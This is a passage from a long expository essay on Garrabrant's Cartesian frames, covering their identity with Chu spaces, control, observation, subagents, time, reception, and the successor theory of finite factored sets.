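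A set is controllable in Garrabrant's sense if the player is α-effective for both the set and its complement. The council controls whether the city builds anything, since it can force {nothing} or {bridge, road}. The mayor controls no set, because both rows contain "nothing".

Game theorists also use a weaker notion, β-effectiveness. A coalition is β-effective for Y if, for every choice by the other players, it has some reply that leads to an outcome in Y. The agent in the previous section who calls heads or tails is β-effective for a right call, but not α-effective for one. Morphisms also preserve this weaker power.

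Another standard property is superadditivity, which means that if one coalition can force Y and a separate coalition can force Z, together they can force an outcome in both. The mayor can force {bridge, nothing} and the council can force {bridge, road}, so together they can force the bridge. Garrabrant's tensor has the same property, because if row a of one frame lies inside Y and row b of the other lies inside Z, every entry in row (a, b) of the tensor lies in both.

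A coalition can still be more powerful than the tensor of its members. In Garrabrant's button game, the two players can force the Earth's survival in a game form that lists only them, but not in their tensor, because it has an extra column.

Marc Pauly turned effectivity into coalition logic, whose formulas express that a coalition can bring about some property. For a single player, such a formula is true when the worlds with that property form an ensurable set. According to Pauly's representation theorem, the effectivity functions that satisfy certain conditions, including superadditivity, are exactly those that come from games. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini found that this can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes.

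For example, suppose a lone player can force any infinite set of natural numbers but no finite set, while the empty coalition can force any set that omits only finitely many numbers. These powers satisfy Pauly's conditions. But in a game with one player, each strategy leads to a single number n, so the player could force the finite set {n}.

### Observation, and game theorists who used Chu spaces

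An effectivity function does not determine what a player can observe. The two agents who call a coin have the same ensurable sets. Every set is trivially observable for the agent who can call only heads, but "the call is right" is not observable for the agent who can call heads or tails.

Another part of game theory has an idea related to observability. A game's extensive form usually makes information explicit through information sets, which show which earlier moves each player can tell apart. In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993) noted that games with the same reduced normal form can have different information sets. They looked for the strategic content of those sets in the normal-form table itself.

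*Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1994) describes "normal form information sets", which capture situations in which a player can make certain decisions as if the player knew that the opponents had chosen from a particular subset of their strategies. The umbrella frame with a forecast seems to fit this description, because its rows include every combination of a choice for rain and a choice for sun. The definitions may not coincide, since the paper's definition concerns sets of opponents' strategies and Garrabrant's concerns sets of worlds. But the paper also gives an algorithm that builds a matching extensive form whenever one exists, which is very close to Garrabrant's aim of recovering the tree from the table.

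Chu spaces had also been used in game theory. Vannucci's *On Game Formats and Chu Spaces* (2004) argued that almost all the usual ways of writing down a game can be presented as Chu spaces. Its references include Moulin and Peleg's paper and Rosenthal's 1972 paper on "effectiveness form". The published version, *Game Formats as Chu Spaces* (2007), appeared thirteen years before Cartesian frames. It mostly ignored morphisms, except for games described by the powers of coalitions. Vannucci's 2024 paper extended the treatment of morphisms to the other formats.

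In Vannucci's matrix for a game form, however, each row is a complete combination of strategies and each column is an outcome, so the matrix is not a Cartesian frame.

| | bridge | road | nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge, approve | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bridge, veto | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| road, approve | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| road, veto | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mayor's and the council's choices are now on the same side of the matrix. If we merge the duplicate rows, one row remains for each outcome. We would get the same matrix if the mayor decided everything, so we cannot tell from the matrix alone who can force what. Vannucci defines α-effectivity in the same paper, but as a separate construction. He also finds it curious that logicians had described their Chu spaces in the language of two-player games.

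### Does a shared notation count?

The table compares the three main precedents with Cartesian frames.

| | Lafont and Streicher's games | Abramsky's systems | Effectivity functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | the same matrix | the same matrix, with probabilities as entries | a list of the sets each coalition can force |
| Morphisms | the same | the same, read as symmetries | not part of the definition; Vannucci added some |
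| Control | not part of the stated aim | absent | ensurable sets, as α-effectivity |
| Observation | not part of the stated aim | questions, but no choices that depend on the answers | absent; normal form information sets are a relative |
| Subagents | not part of the stated aim | absent | members of a coalition, from a fixed list of players |

One could still defend Garrabrant's originality by arguing that the earlier work used the same notation for a different purpose. This is convincing for Lafont and Streicher, whose players could just as well be vectors and linear maps. It also mostly holds for Abramsky, who wanted models of physics. Like Garrabrant, he gave the bare matrix an interpretation and looked at how much of a subject it captured, but he could check his morphisms against a notion of symmetry that physicists already had.

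The reply is much weaker for effectivity functions, because they share a purpose with frames as well as a definition. Both describe what agents can bring about, regardless of what those agents want. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast their approach with social choice theory, using Arrow's theorem on combining individual preferences into a group preference. They say that frames deal with actions instead of preferences, and that a group can have options its members lack. But effectivity functions, which come from the study of voting, also describe powers separately from preferences and give coalitions powers that no member has alone. The body of the 2021 paper mentions neither effectivity functions nor coalition logic.

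The two approaches differ more over who the agents are. Game theorists normally start with a list of players, while Garrabrant wanted to compare different ways of drawing the boundary around an agent. A definition in the 2021 paper shows both the overlap and the difference. It uses three sets X, Y and Z and a function from X × Y × Z to W. A team member chooses from X and faces an environment Y × Z, while the whole team chooses from X × Y and faces only Z. The member is called a "multiplicative subagent" of the team. This is a three-player game form in which we compare one player with a coalition of two. But the relation applies to any two frames that can be put in this form up to duplicate rows and columns, even if nobody has named the players.

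The paper also defines "additive subagents", which face the same environment as the larger agent but have fewer options. The driver who has committed not to take the country road is an additive subagent of the driver who has not yet decided. The committed driver is not a separate member of any coalition in the original game, since she and the undecided driver are the same person at different times.

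## What did the reading in terms of agents add?

If we read the rows of a matrix as an agent's options and the columns as its circumstances, we can ask whether the agent controls the facts it observes, or whether one agent is part of another. Garrabrant turned such questions into definitions that use only the matrix, its morphisms and the set W of possible worlds, so a Chu space theorist could have written nearly all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues call the treatment of subagents a novel contribution, though a systematic search of the literature on Chu spaces could still prove them wrong. Several of the notions closely resemble ones in game theory or ordinary category theory.

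### An agent cannot control what it observes

If a frame C = (A, E, ·) has at least one environment option, then no set S of worlds is both controllable and observable in C.

To prove this, suppose S is observable and some column e is mixed, with a₀ · e outside S and a₁ · e inside it. Since S is observable, the agent has a row a for the policy "if S, do a₀, and otherwise do a₁". If a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, then a · e = a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside an observable set.

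If S is controllable, one row lies wholly inside S and another wholly outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so every column is mixed. Since there is at least one column, S cannot be observable.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gets a sharper result from the same argument. If an agent can ensure an observable set S, some row lies inside S, so every column has an entry in S. Because S is observable, a column with one entry in S lies entirely in S. The whole matrix is therefore in S, so S would have happened whatever the agent did.

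Over the usual two-letter alphabet, observation is almost trivial. If {1} is observable, every column is all 1s or all 0s, so the rows are identical and the agent has no real choice. This may be one reason work on two-valued Chu spaces did not lead to the idea of observation.

The mayor who proposes a bridge or a road has a frame with three worlds. If the council vetoes the proposal, the result is "nothing" whichever option the mayor chose, and if it approves, the result is never "nothing". The set {nothing} is therefore observable for the mayor. The mayor can carry out "if nothing, do a₀, and otherwise do a₁" by doing a₁, because both options have the same result under a veto. As we saw, the council controls this set.

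Garrabrant took the theorem as a hint of an arrow of time, in which the facts an agent can observe come "before" the facts it controls. This reading needs some caution, because an observable fact can come later than the agent's choice if the choice makes no difference when the fact holds. In the mayor's case, for example, the veto comes after the proposal.

Garrabrant's fourth post, *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, also defines control in terms of morphisms. Let 1_S be the frame with one row, in which each world of S appears once. A morphism from 1_S to C picks a row of C, as a morphism from the bystander's frame 1 does, but the whole row must lie in S, so one exists exactly when S is ensurable. Similarly, S is controllable exactly when there is a morphism to C from the sum of 1_S and the corresponding frame for the worlds outside S.

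Garrabrant also claimed there that a sum of two frames controls only what one of them already controls, and a reader, Ramana Kumar, replied with a counterexample. In a simple counterexample, one agent can only say yes and another can only say no. Neither controls the answer, but a supervisor who picks between them does.

These definitions do not require that anything really chooses. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, illustrated control with the climate in an issue of his Alignment Newsletter about the sequence. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets either melt or stay frozen. The world is hot if the sunlight is trapped and the ice melts, neutral if only one of these happens, and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and can prevent it from being hot, but it controls nothing.

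Shah picked this example because treating the atmosphere as an agent is unnatural. He noted that a frame takes choice as fundamental, so it describes agency "from the inside" and does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. Whoever writes down a frame has already decided which part of the world makes choices. The theorem about control and observation holds without that decision, but there would then be little reason to call the rows options or to ask what they can force.

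### Agents inside agents

In the frame ⊥, the agent simply picks a world. Garrabrant calls the agent of C a subagent of the agent of D, written C ◃ D, if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning that it is the composite of a morphism from C to D and a morphism from D to ⊥.

A morphism from C to ⊥ amounts to a column of C, so the definition requires that, for every column e of C, there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D with h(f) = e. The equation for morphisms then gives a · e = g(a) ⋆ f for every row a. So whatever circumstances e the agent of C may face, each of its choices a has the same result as the choice g(a) by D's agent in circumstances f. Different columns of C may need different morphisms.

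Garrabrant proved that this is equivalent to a more intuitive condition, in which the smaller agent plays a game whose outcomes are the larger agent's options. Let D = (B, F, ⋆), and let Z = (A, X, ⋄) be a frame whose "worlds" are the elements of B. We can combine the two into a frame with rows A and columns X × F, whose entries are

(a ⋄ x) ⋆ f.

Then C ◃ D exactly when C is biextensionally equivalent to such a combination for some Z. In his example of a football team, a is one player's choice, x is what the teammates do, and a ⋄ x is the whole team's resulting play. The opponents and the referee are part of f.

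In another of his examples, Alice leads a team of two that will have either cake or pie for dessert. She can choose one herself or leave the decision to Bob.

| Alice | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| cake | cake | cake |
| pie | pie | pie |
| leave it to Bob | cake | pie |

The team as a whole simply picks a dessert, so its frame has two rows and one column.

| Team | |
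|---|---|
| cake | cake |
| pie | pie |

Alice is a subagent of the team because, for each of her two columns, there is a morphism from her frame to the team's that maps the team's only column to that column. For the column in which Bob would pick cake, the morphism sends "cake" and "leave it to Bob" to the team's choice of cake, and "pie" to its choice of pie. For the other column, a second morphism sends "leave it to Bob" to pie instead.

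Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the team, which means that her choices and Bob's can together produce every option the team has. In terms of morphisms, C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when C ◃ D and D* ◃ C*, where the star stands for the dual.

An agent that has given up some of its options, like the driver who has ruled out the country road, is an additive subagent of the original agent. If Alice promises not to leave the decision to Bob, she becomes an additive subagent of her earlier self. The promise deletes the third row of her frame. The two columns are then identical, and merging them gives the team's frame.

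The team's frame and Alice's frame are therefore subagents of each other, although they are not biextensionally equivalent. So "subagent" can't simply mean "smaller agent", in the way that a proper subset is smaller than the set that contains it.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that every case of subagency combines the two kinds. If C ◃ D, there is a frame M such that C is a multiplicative subagent of M, and M is an additive subagent of D. To build M, we keep only the options of D that C's agent and its teammates can bring about. For example, a group of children may be deciding between baseball and football. Once they settle on football, the group is an additive subagent of its earlier self, and each child on the football team is a multiplicative subagent of the group.

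If we first merge duplicate rows and columns, C is an additive subagent of D exactly when there is a monomorphism from C to D. In category theory, a monomorphism is a standard way to express that one object is part of another. It is an arrow that gives different results when composed after different arrows. For Chu spaces, this means that its forward map sends different rows to different rows and its backward map reaches every column of the source. A reader of the posts pointed out that this standard notion is stronger than Garrabrant's general notion of subagency.

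The multiplicative kind compares a member with a coalition, as in the game forms of the previous section. The single condition that covers both kinds without a list of players seems to be new. Category theorists could have stated it at any time, but it is hard to see why they would have wanted to treat being on a team and being bound by a promise as instances of one relation. Garrabrant argued that the two belong together and offered the simplicity of the definition as partial support.

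That simplicity is of limited help to a reader. Shah left the general definition out of his summary because he found it too unintuitive, although he explained teams and commitments separately. He was otherwise favourable. He wrote that people in AI safety had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent but had no good way to formalise it, and he liked being able to compare different lines precisely. He also said he could skip most of the proofs and still reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems.

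### Removing unwanted columns

The sum and the tensor can produce environments that make no sense in the situation we want to describe. Garrabrant illustrates this for the sum with a prisoner's dilemma, in which Alice and Bob each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The worlds are Alice's payoffs. If she has committed to cooperating, her frame has the single row 2 0, with the first entry for Bob cooperating and the second for Bob defecting. If she has committed to defecting, the row is 3 1. The sum of these frames has four columns, though we might expect it to describe Alice before she commits, with one column for each of Bob's two choices.

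| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Bob can't see Alice's choice, so the last two columns should not be there. The sum includes them because it pairs every column of one frame with every column of the other.

A sub-sum deletes some of the columns but keeps enough to preserve the original frames. If C has rows A and D has rows B, then keeping only the rows from A must give a frame biextensionally equivalent to C, and keeping only the rows from B must give one biextensionally equivalent to D. In the example, the top row must still contain both 2 and 0, and the bottom row both 3 and 1. Of the sixteen ways to choose which columns to keep, seven meet both conditions.

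The first two columns pass, as we wanted. So do the last two, which describe a Bob who chooses between copying Alice and doing the opposite. The matrix alone does not determine which sub-sum is right, because that depends on whether Bob can see what Alice does.

Category theory already provided the sub-sum we wanted. We can glue the two committed frames along a frame with no rows and two columns, one for each of Bob's choices. By the general formula for colimits, the result has both of Alice's rows and only those pairs of columns in which Bob makes the same choice. Sub-sums are more flexible. For example, they also let us delete just one of the four columns, which no colimit of this kind can do.

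Sub-tensors apply the same idea to teams. We again delete columns, and we must be able to recover each member's frame by treating the other member as part of the environment. If X is the set of columns we keep, the frame with rows A and columns B × X must be equivalent to C, and the frame with rows B and columns A × X must be equivalent to D.

The tensor in the game with two buttons has an extra column, in which the Earth is destroyed whatever the players do. If we delete that column, we can still recover each player's frame. If we delete the other column instead, the Earth never survives, and we can't recover either player's frame. So there are exactly two sub-tensors, the full tensor and the one without the extra column.

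The two constructions also explain the names of the two kinds of subagent. Up to duplicates, C is an additive subagent of D exactly when D is a sub-sum of C and some other frame, and a multiplicative subagent exactly when D is a sub-tensor of C and some other frame. The definitions are in plain Chu space language, but they come from comparing the older operations with stories about people, and without such a story there is no reason to object to the extra columns.

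### Coarser worlds

Garrabrant used the translation between alphabets described earlier to represent the same situation in more or less detail. Here, a function p sends each detailed world to a coarser one.

An agent can ensure or prevent the same properties in a detailed frame as in a coarse one, provided those properties can be stated in terms of the coarser worlds. If p maps the detailed worlds to the coarse ones, then a row of the coarse frame lies inside a set T exactly when the same row of the detailed frame lies inside the set of worlds that p sends into T.

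Observation does depend on it. Suppose a dinner guest brings red or white wine, and the host serves meat or fish. The guest can call ahead to ask about the food, and the detailed worlds include whether the guest called.

| | meat | fish |
|---|---|---|
| bring red | red, meat | red, fish |
| bring white | white, meat | white, fish |
| call, then match | red, meat, call | white, fish, call |
| call, then clash | white, meat, call | red, fish, call |

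"The host serves meat" is not observable in this frame. To condition on it, the guest would need a row with the entries "red, meat" and "white, fish". The third row comes close, but its worlds also contain a telephone call, so they are different worlds.

If we ignore the call, the four rows contain every combination of a wine for meat and a wine for fish, so the food becomes observable. Describing the world more coarsely can make a property observable, as it does here. It never makes an observable property unobservable if the coarser description can still express that property, because rows that agreed under the finer description still agree under the coarser one.

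*Functors and Coarse Worlds* explains why. To observe S, an agent must be able to act so that the outcome is indistinguishable from that of one constant policy inside S and from that of another outside it. An agent following a conditional policy differs internally from one following a constant policy, and it can observe S only if the description leaves that difference out.

This has an awkward consequence for agents that are part of the world they observe. If each world included the state of the guest's brain, even silently noticing the food would change the world. The guest might then count as observing almost nothing that we would ordinarily say they see. Garrabrant hoped that his notions would depend less on exactly where we draw the agent's boundary, but they still depend on how much detail we include in the worlds.

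The change of alphabet can be defined without agents, and the idea of comparing levels of detail is older in decision theory. Garrabrant and colleagues relate it to a problem that Leonard Savage raised about "small worlds", the simplified models in which people make decisions. The problem is what guarantees that the best act in a small world would still be best in a more detailed one. Frames give a precise way to move between the two models, but they can't solve Savage's problem on their own because they contain neither probabilities nor preferences.

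### Three more definitions of observation

Garrabrant's eleventh post gives eight equivalent definitions of observability, including the original one about conditional policies. They apply to any division of W into finitely many parts, such as the worlds with meat and the worlds with fish. Three of the others show different aspects of observing, and the dinner guest illustrates them, now with the telephone call left out of the description. A guest who can call has four rows, and a guest who cannot has only "red" and "white".

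One definition of observability uses assumptions. Assuming a part S of the division means keeping only the columns that lie wholly inside S. The division is observable exactly when the product of the resulting frames, one for each part, is biextensionally equivalent to the original frame. Assuming meat leaves one column with two possible wines, and so does assuming fish. The product of these two frames has four rows, one for each pair of wines. It matches the frame of the guest who can call, but not that of the guest who can't.

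A second definition uses a team. The division is observable exactly when the frame is equivalent to a tensor of agents, one for each part, where each agent is powerless outside its own part. An agent is powerless outside S if, in every column where one of its options leads to a world outside S, all its options lead to that same world. We can think of the guest as two people, one who chooses the wine if there is meat and one who chooses it if there is fish. This is the first person's frame.

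| | meat | fish, other brings red | fish, other brings white |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red, meat | red, fish | white, fish |
| white | white, meat | red, fish | white, fish |

The second person's frame has the same form, with meat and fish swapped. The tensor of the two frames has four rows and two columns, like the frame of the guest who can call.

Garrabrant connected these two definitions with a distinction in decision theory. An "updateful" agent rules out worlds as it learns about them, whereas an "updateless" agent chooses a policy for all of them in advance. The definition with assumptions guarantees each smaller agent that the world lies in its part, while the definition with a team guarantees only that the agent's choices make no difference if the world lies elsewhere. Garrabrant preferred the definition with a team, even though it is more complicated, because he expected it to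 work better for approximate observation, since it makes sense to speak of an agent that has only a slight effect on the other worlds.

The last definition of observability uses two operations. Internalising a property lets the agent decide it, as far as the original frame allows. Externalising a property lets the environment decide it, while the agent chooses in advance what to do in each case. For agents with at least one option, a property is observable exactly when internalising it and then externalising it produces a frame equivalent to the original.

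For the guest who can call, internalising the food gives an agent who chooses both the food and the wine. Externalising the food again gives an agent who chooses one wine for meat and one for fish, which is the original frame. For the guest who can't call, the same two steps also give a frame with four rows, but the original frame had two, so the food is not observable.

Shah found this part of the sequence the most interesting. He explained that the environment must have all the control over whatever the agent observes, and the agent must have every conditional policy. He noted that the essay *Knowledge is Freedom* describes observation similarly. Game theorists' normal form information sets, described in the previous section, are also related.

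All eight definitions make observation all or nothing, as Shah also pointed out. Suppose the guest can call, but the only wine shop won't sell customers who have asked for advice a wine that clashes with the food. The guest can still bring red, bring white, or call and match. Only the row "call, then clash" is missing, but that makes the food unobservable, even though the guest can find out what it is by calling.

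Garrabrant suggested two weaker versions but left them for later work. An agent might only need to distinguish between two sets of worlds that don't cover every case, or only need to carry out certain kinds of conditional policy.

Each definition makes sense for a bare Chu space, and the product and tensor were already standard. But asking what an agent's choice can depend on gives a reason to look for these decompositions. Of the notions in the posts, observability seems to owe the most to the agent interpretation.

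### Time

A frame does not represent time, so if the agent makes several moves, each row must contain a complete plan for all of them. This hides what the agent learns along the way. Suppose our guest first chooses to travel by car or train, then hears what the host will serve, and finally picks a wine. Each world is a combination of transport, food and wine. The guest has two ways to travel and four plans for the wine, so the frame has eight rows, and it has two columns, for meat and fish.

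The food is not observable in this frame. To condition on it completely, the guest would need a row for "go by car and bring red if there is meat, but go by train and bring white if there is fish". No such row exists, because the guest travels before hearing about the food. But the guest can still choose the wine based on the food.

Garrabrant expressed this by externalising the earlier move. This means first grouping the guest's options by how they settle the transport, which puts four rows in the "car" group and four in the "train" group. The environment now picks a group as well as the food, so there are four columns. The guest picks one option from each group in advance, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 rows. In general, if G is the set of groups, the new columns are pairs (b, e) of a group b and an old column e. A new row q consists of one option q(b) from each group b, and its entry in column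 (b, e) is q(b) · e.

The sixteen rows contain every way to choose a wine for each of the four combinations of transport and food, so the guest can condition on the food, which is now observable. The transport is observable too, but the guest no longer controls it. Garrabrant says the food is observable "after" the transport.

If we externalise the plan for the wine instead, the guest is left with the choice of car or train. This choice can depend on the plan, but it still can't depend on the food, so the food remains unobservable. The frame therefore shows that the guest learns about the food in time to choose the wine but not the means of travel.

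For a longer process, Garrabrant used a sequence of increasingly fine divisions of W, each recording the history up to some moment. Externalising them one after another gives a sequence of frames. Each later agent is a multiplicative subagent of the earlier ones, since the full agent is a team of its earlier and later selves. Garrabrant proved that the agent can only lose controllable sets and only gain observable ones along the sequence. In Shah's chess example, by her third move Alice no longer controls her first two moves, but she can observe her opponent's first two.

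This derives time only partly from the frame, because Garrabrant supplied the divisions that record the history. The frame then determines what the agent can control and observe at each stage. Garrabrant acknowledged that he had only begun to explore the idea. He proposed, among other things, looking at every pair of divisions for which some part of the agent can choose the first while observing the second. He thought the best such pairs might look like time but did not work this out.

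Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson had already gone further in this respect in 1994, with an algorithm that recovers a tree of moves from a table. Garrabrant's approach has the advantage that it applies to properties of worlds at any level of detail and treats the agent's earlier and later selves as agents in the same formalism.

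## How was the identity noticed, and what followed?

Garrabrant announced the formalism and its identity with Chu spaces on the same day, 22 October 2020. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he stated the identity before giving the formal definition. Nothing he is known to have published shows how long he had known of it, or who told him.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2020 | Garrabrant publishes the first of twelve posts and states the identity |
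| 25 October 2020 | He gives the first talk on the subject |
| 26 October 2020 | The second post directs readers to the work on Chu spaces |
| 11 November 2020 | The last of the twelve posts appears |
| 16 February 2021 | A forum post compares frames with "generalised models" |
| 23 May 2021 | Garrabrant publishes a successor theory, finite factored sets |
| September 2021 | The paper for philosophers appears |
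| 6 November 2021 | A tutorial on Chu spaces appears on LessWrong |

### What Garrabrant wrote in 2020

Garrabrant wrote in the first post that he had developed the ideas slowly over the previous year, with a lot of help from conversations. He thanked twelve people by name, including David Girardo and Edward Kmett, a programmer known for software libraries built on category theory. Someone with Kmett's background could have recognised a Chu space immediately, but Garrabrant did not say what any of the twelve contributed. Both men are thanked again in the 2021 paper, also without details.

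In the slides for his first talk, Garrabrant listed Hutter's model of an agent, Pearl's work on causality, and game theory as the theory's three "conceptual parents". He didn't list Chu spaces, although he wrote Chu(W) for the category of frames a few slides later. He may have started from theories of agency and found the mathematics afterwards. But the list may cover only his motives, so he could also have come across Chu spaces early and seen that they suited a problem he already had.

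In the second post, *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant directed readers to Pratt's guide to papers on Chu spaces and to nLab, and wrote that he was taking much of his notation from linear logic. He made an exception for the dual of C, which logicians write as C^⊥. Elsewhere in mathematics, B^A usually stands for the maps from A to B, so C^⊥ looks like the maps from ⊥ to C, but the dual is equivalent to the maps from C to ⊥. Garrabrant called the convention "horrible notation" and used a star instead.

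Among earlier discoverers, Barr, Pratt, and Barwise and Seligman all wrote about how they came to Chu spaces. No comparable account by Garrabrant has turned up in his posts, the comments on them, or his talks and interviews.

### How much could he have reached on his own?

Garrabrant plausibly arrived at the matrix independently, but this is undocumented. Two of his three "parents" lead to it in a single step. In Hutter's model, a complete policy and a deterministic environment produce one history of actions and observations. If we ignore the individual time steps, we have a function from policies and environments to histories, which is a Cartesian frame. Replacing the payoffs in a normal-form game with outcomes also gives a Cartesian frame.

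The definitions in the first post support this a little. Control and observation are defined using only the matrix, so someone who had never heard of Chu spaces could have written those definitions and the proof that no agent controls what it observes. But authors often explain ideas in a different order than they found them.

Garrabrant's working habits are weaker evidence that he derived the frames independently. Daniel Filan interviewed him in June 2021 for the AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. Garrabrant, who has a doctorate in combinatorics, said that he was "not a particularly scholarly person" and found it hard to work out what other people had already done. He also said that he had mostly been thinking by himself for the past year, but that year includes only the last few months before he published the frames.

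Garrabrant, however, probably took at least some of the operations from existing work on Chu spaces. His list includes par, which he expected to use rarely and added for completeness, and an author is unlikely to invent an operation he has little use for. He also described most of the second and third posts as standard facts about Chu spaces. The borrowed notation alone does not prove that he borrowed the ideas, because anyone who thinks about agents might invent an operation for choosing which of two games to play and then look up the standard symbol for it.

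It is less clear whether Garrabrant found the morphisms independently. In the second post, he suggested that a morphism from C to D gives D's agent a way to "strategy-steal" from C's agent, and so to do anything that C's agent can do. This is a natural way to compare agents, and trying to make it precise could lead to the equation for morphisms, but he did not say that he reached the equation this way. If an independent discovery must include both the matrix and the equation, the evidence does not establish Garrabrant as an independent discoverer alongside Barr and Chu, or Barwise and Seligman.

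### Traffic between the two literatures

In the first post, Garrabrant wrote that he was looking for collaborators, and that a good outcome would be a "decent-sized group" on the forums who found frames as natural to use as the standard model of an agent. He scheduled talks and office hours for four Sundays. He also wrote that the new perspective seemed more important to him than the mathematical structure.

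In the comments on *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, readers tested statements about subagents and morphisms, and one constructed a counterexample from a degenerate case where a set of morphisms was empty.

The comparison with generalised models in February 2021 added probabilities, which frames lack. It turns a frame into a probability distribution over triples (a, e, w) of an agent option, an environment option and a world. A triple has positive probability exactly when a and e together produce w. The umbrella frame without a forecast has two options on each side and four worlds, so only four of its sixteen triples have positive probability. Many distributions fit the same frame. Forgetting the probabilities gives a functor back to the category of frames, and according to the post, every frame and every morphism can be obtained this way.

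Decision theorists usually want probabilities for the environment alone, but this translation also assigns them to the agent's own options. Every option must have a positive probability, because it produces some world in each column. The division by zero in the five-and-ten problem cannot occur only because the definition excludes an agent that is certain of what it will do. The post connected frames to another formalism from AI alignment but used no results about Chu spaces.

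Ramana Kumar, who had found the counterexample to a claim in the fourth post, also formalised Cartesian frames in HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. He mentioned the work, which had recently become public, in the chat during a 2021 talk by Garrabrant, transcribed as *Finite Factored Sets*. Kumar said he chose HOL mainly because it could do the job and he knew it well. Because of the identity, his checked theorems also hold for Chu spaces. Another forum reader formalised an example of a Chu space in a theorem prover called Avalog, and thought the program might also check proofs about frames.

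The September 2021 paper was the most direct attempt to reach academic readers. Garrabrant's two coauthors, from the University of California, Irvine, rewrote the material for philosophers. They presented frames mainly as matrices, because decision theorists are used to them, and put most of the category theory in an appendix. They still filed the preprint under category theory, where specialists in Chu spaces were more likely to see it.

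The paper cites only one work on Chu spaces, Barr's 1979 monograph, as a reference for star-autonomous categories. The authors made a new connection outside that literature by comparing their coarse worlds with possibility semantics, a branch of logic in which a possibility may leave some statements undecided.

Two months later, a LessWrong member published a tutorial on Chu spaces, based mostly on Pratt's lecture notes. It opens by remarking that readers may have heard of Chu spaces "around here", which suggests that Cartesian frames had made the term familiar on the forum. The author planned a sequel on linear logic and Cartesian frames.

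In all of these exchanges, ideas passed from the Chu literature to people interested in agents, or among those people. No specialist in Chu spaces is known to have cited Cartesian frames.

### Later uptake

The page of the first post lists other forum posts and comments that link to it. The list runs to November 2025.

| Year | Links |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 17 |
| 2021 | 20 |
| 2022 | 9 |
| 2023 | 4 |
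| 2024 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 |

Eleven of the links from 2020 come from other posts in Garrabrant's sequence. Many of the later ones come from surveys of the field, prize announcements and passing comments. Five come from discussions of "boundaries" between 2022 and 2024, whose participants shared Garrabrant's interest in where to draw the line around an agent. The only link from 2025 is in a general post about AI safety interventions. Counting links is a crude measure, since it misses academic papers and doesn't show whether anyone used the mathematics. Still, the number of links declined after 2021, and the group of regular users Garrabrant had hoped for does not seem to have formed.

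The interpretation seems to have been more influential than the algebra. Ben Pace, reviewing the first post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2020, wrote that it had given him a new philosophical perspective on his own life. He took from it the idea that having more agency means being able to force more facts to be true. He missed this idea the first few times he read the mathematics and understood it only after working through some examples. He raised his vote for the post to +9 for reasons unrelated to Chu spaces.

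### Why Garrabrant moved on

Garrabrant soon stopped developing frames. He told Filan that late in 2020, once he had finished with them, he asked himself what they were missing and concluded that they assumed too much. He had set out to derive notions such as time that other theories assume, but the frames still assumed a function from A × E to W.

Garrabrant had two objections to this. First, a function is a special kind of relation, in which each pair of options goes with exactly one world, and he wanted to start with the relation and explain what makes it a function. Second, the expression A × E assumes that the agent's option and the environment's option can vary independently, and he wanted to know what makes a set of possibilities behave like such a product.

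Finite factored sets are his attempt to answer that question. A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts, so we can think of the partition as a question and its parts as the possible answers. A factorization is a collection of partitions, each with more than one part, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one element of the set. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization of it.

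The four umbrella worlds, ur, us, nr and ns, are a small example. The questions "Does the agent have an umbrella?" and "Is it raining?" form a factorization because each pair of answers leaves one world. "Does the agent have an umbrella?" and "Does the umbrella match the weather?" also form one, where a match means an umbrella in rain or none in sun. For instance, if the agent has an umbrella and it matches the weather, only ur is left. A set with four elements has four factorizations, including the trivial one, which has a single question that identifies the element.

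Garrabrant defines time using the factors, which are the partitions that make up the factorization. The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its answer. One partition comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, and two are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. The table shows what this means for the two factorizations of the umbrella worlds.

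| Question | History, with umbrella and weather as factors | History, with umbrella and match as factors |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella? | umbrella | umbrella |
| Raining? | weather | umbrella, match |
| Match? | umbrella, weather | match |

In the middle column, the umbrella and the weather are orthogonal, and both come before the match. In the last column, the weather comes after the umbrella. Garrabrant hoped to infer the right factorization from data instead of choosing it. When he adds probabilities, the factors act as independent sources of randomness. Suppose it rains on a third of days and the agent sometimes carries an umbrella, without regard to the weather. The agent's choice then matches the weather on a third of the days with an umbrella and two thirds of the days without one. Since the umbrella and the match are not independent, they cannot be the two factors.

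A frame can be translated into this language. When Kumar compared the underlying set S of a factored set with the worlds of a frame, Garrabrant replied that S corresponds to A × E instead. The worlds then form a partition of S that groups together the pairs of options leading to the same world. In the umbrella frame with a forecast and a meteor, S has twelve elements, one for each cell. The partition has five parts, four with two cells each and one, for the meteor, with the other four. A separate evaluation function is unnecessary because the part containing a cell is the world that results.

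Garrabrant carried some of the older theory over to factored sets. In Cartesian frames, every morphism from a subagent C to ⊥ factors through the larger agent D, which he reads as placing D between C and the world. For factored sets, he proposed that C is a subagent of D if C and the world are orthogonal given D. For example, if a team affects the world only through its official decisions, then once we know those decisions, we learn nothing more about the world from what one member argued for in private. Unlike the old condition, the new one stays the same if we swap C with the world, and Garrabrant thought the translation might have lost something. He also told Filan that he was now somewhat more confused about how to define an agent.

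### Did the Chu literature play a part?

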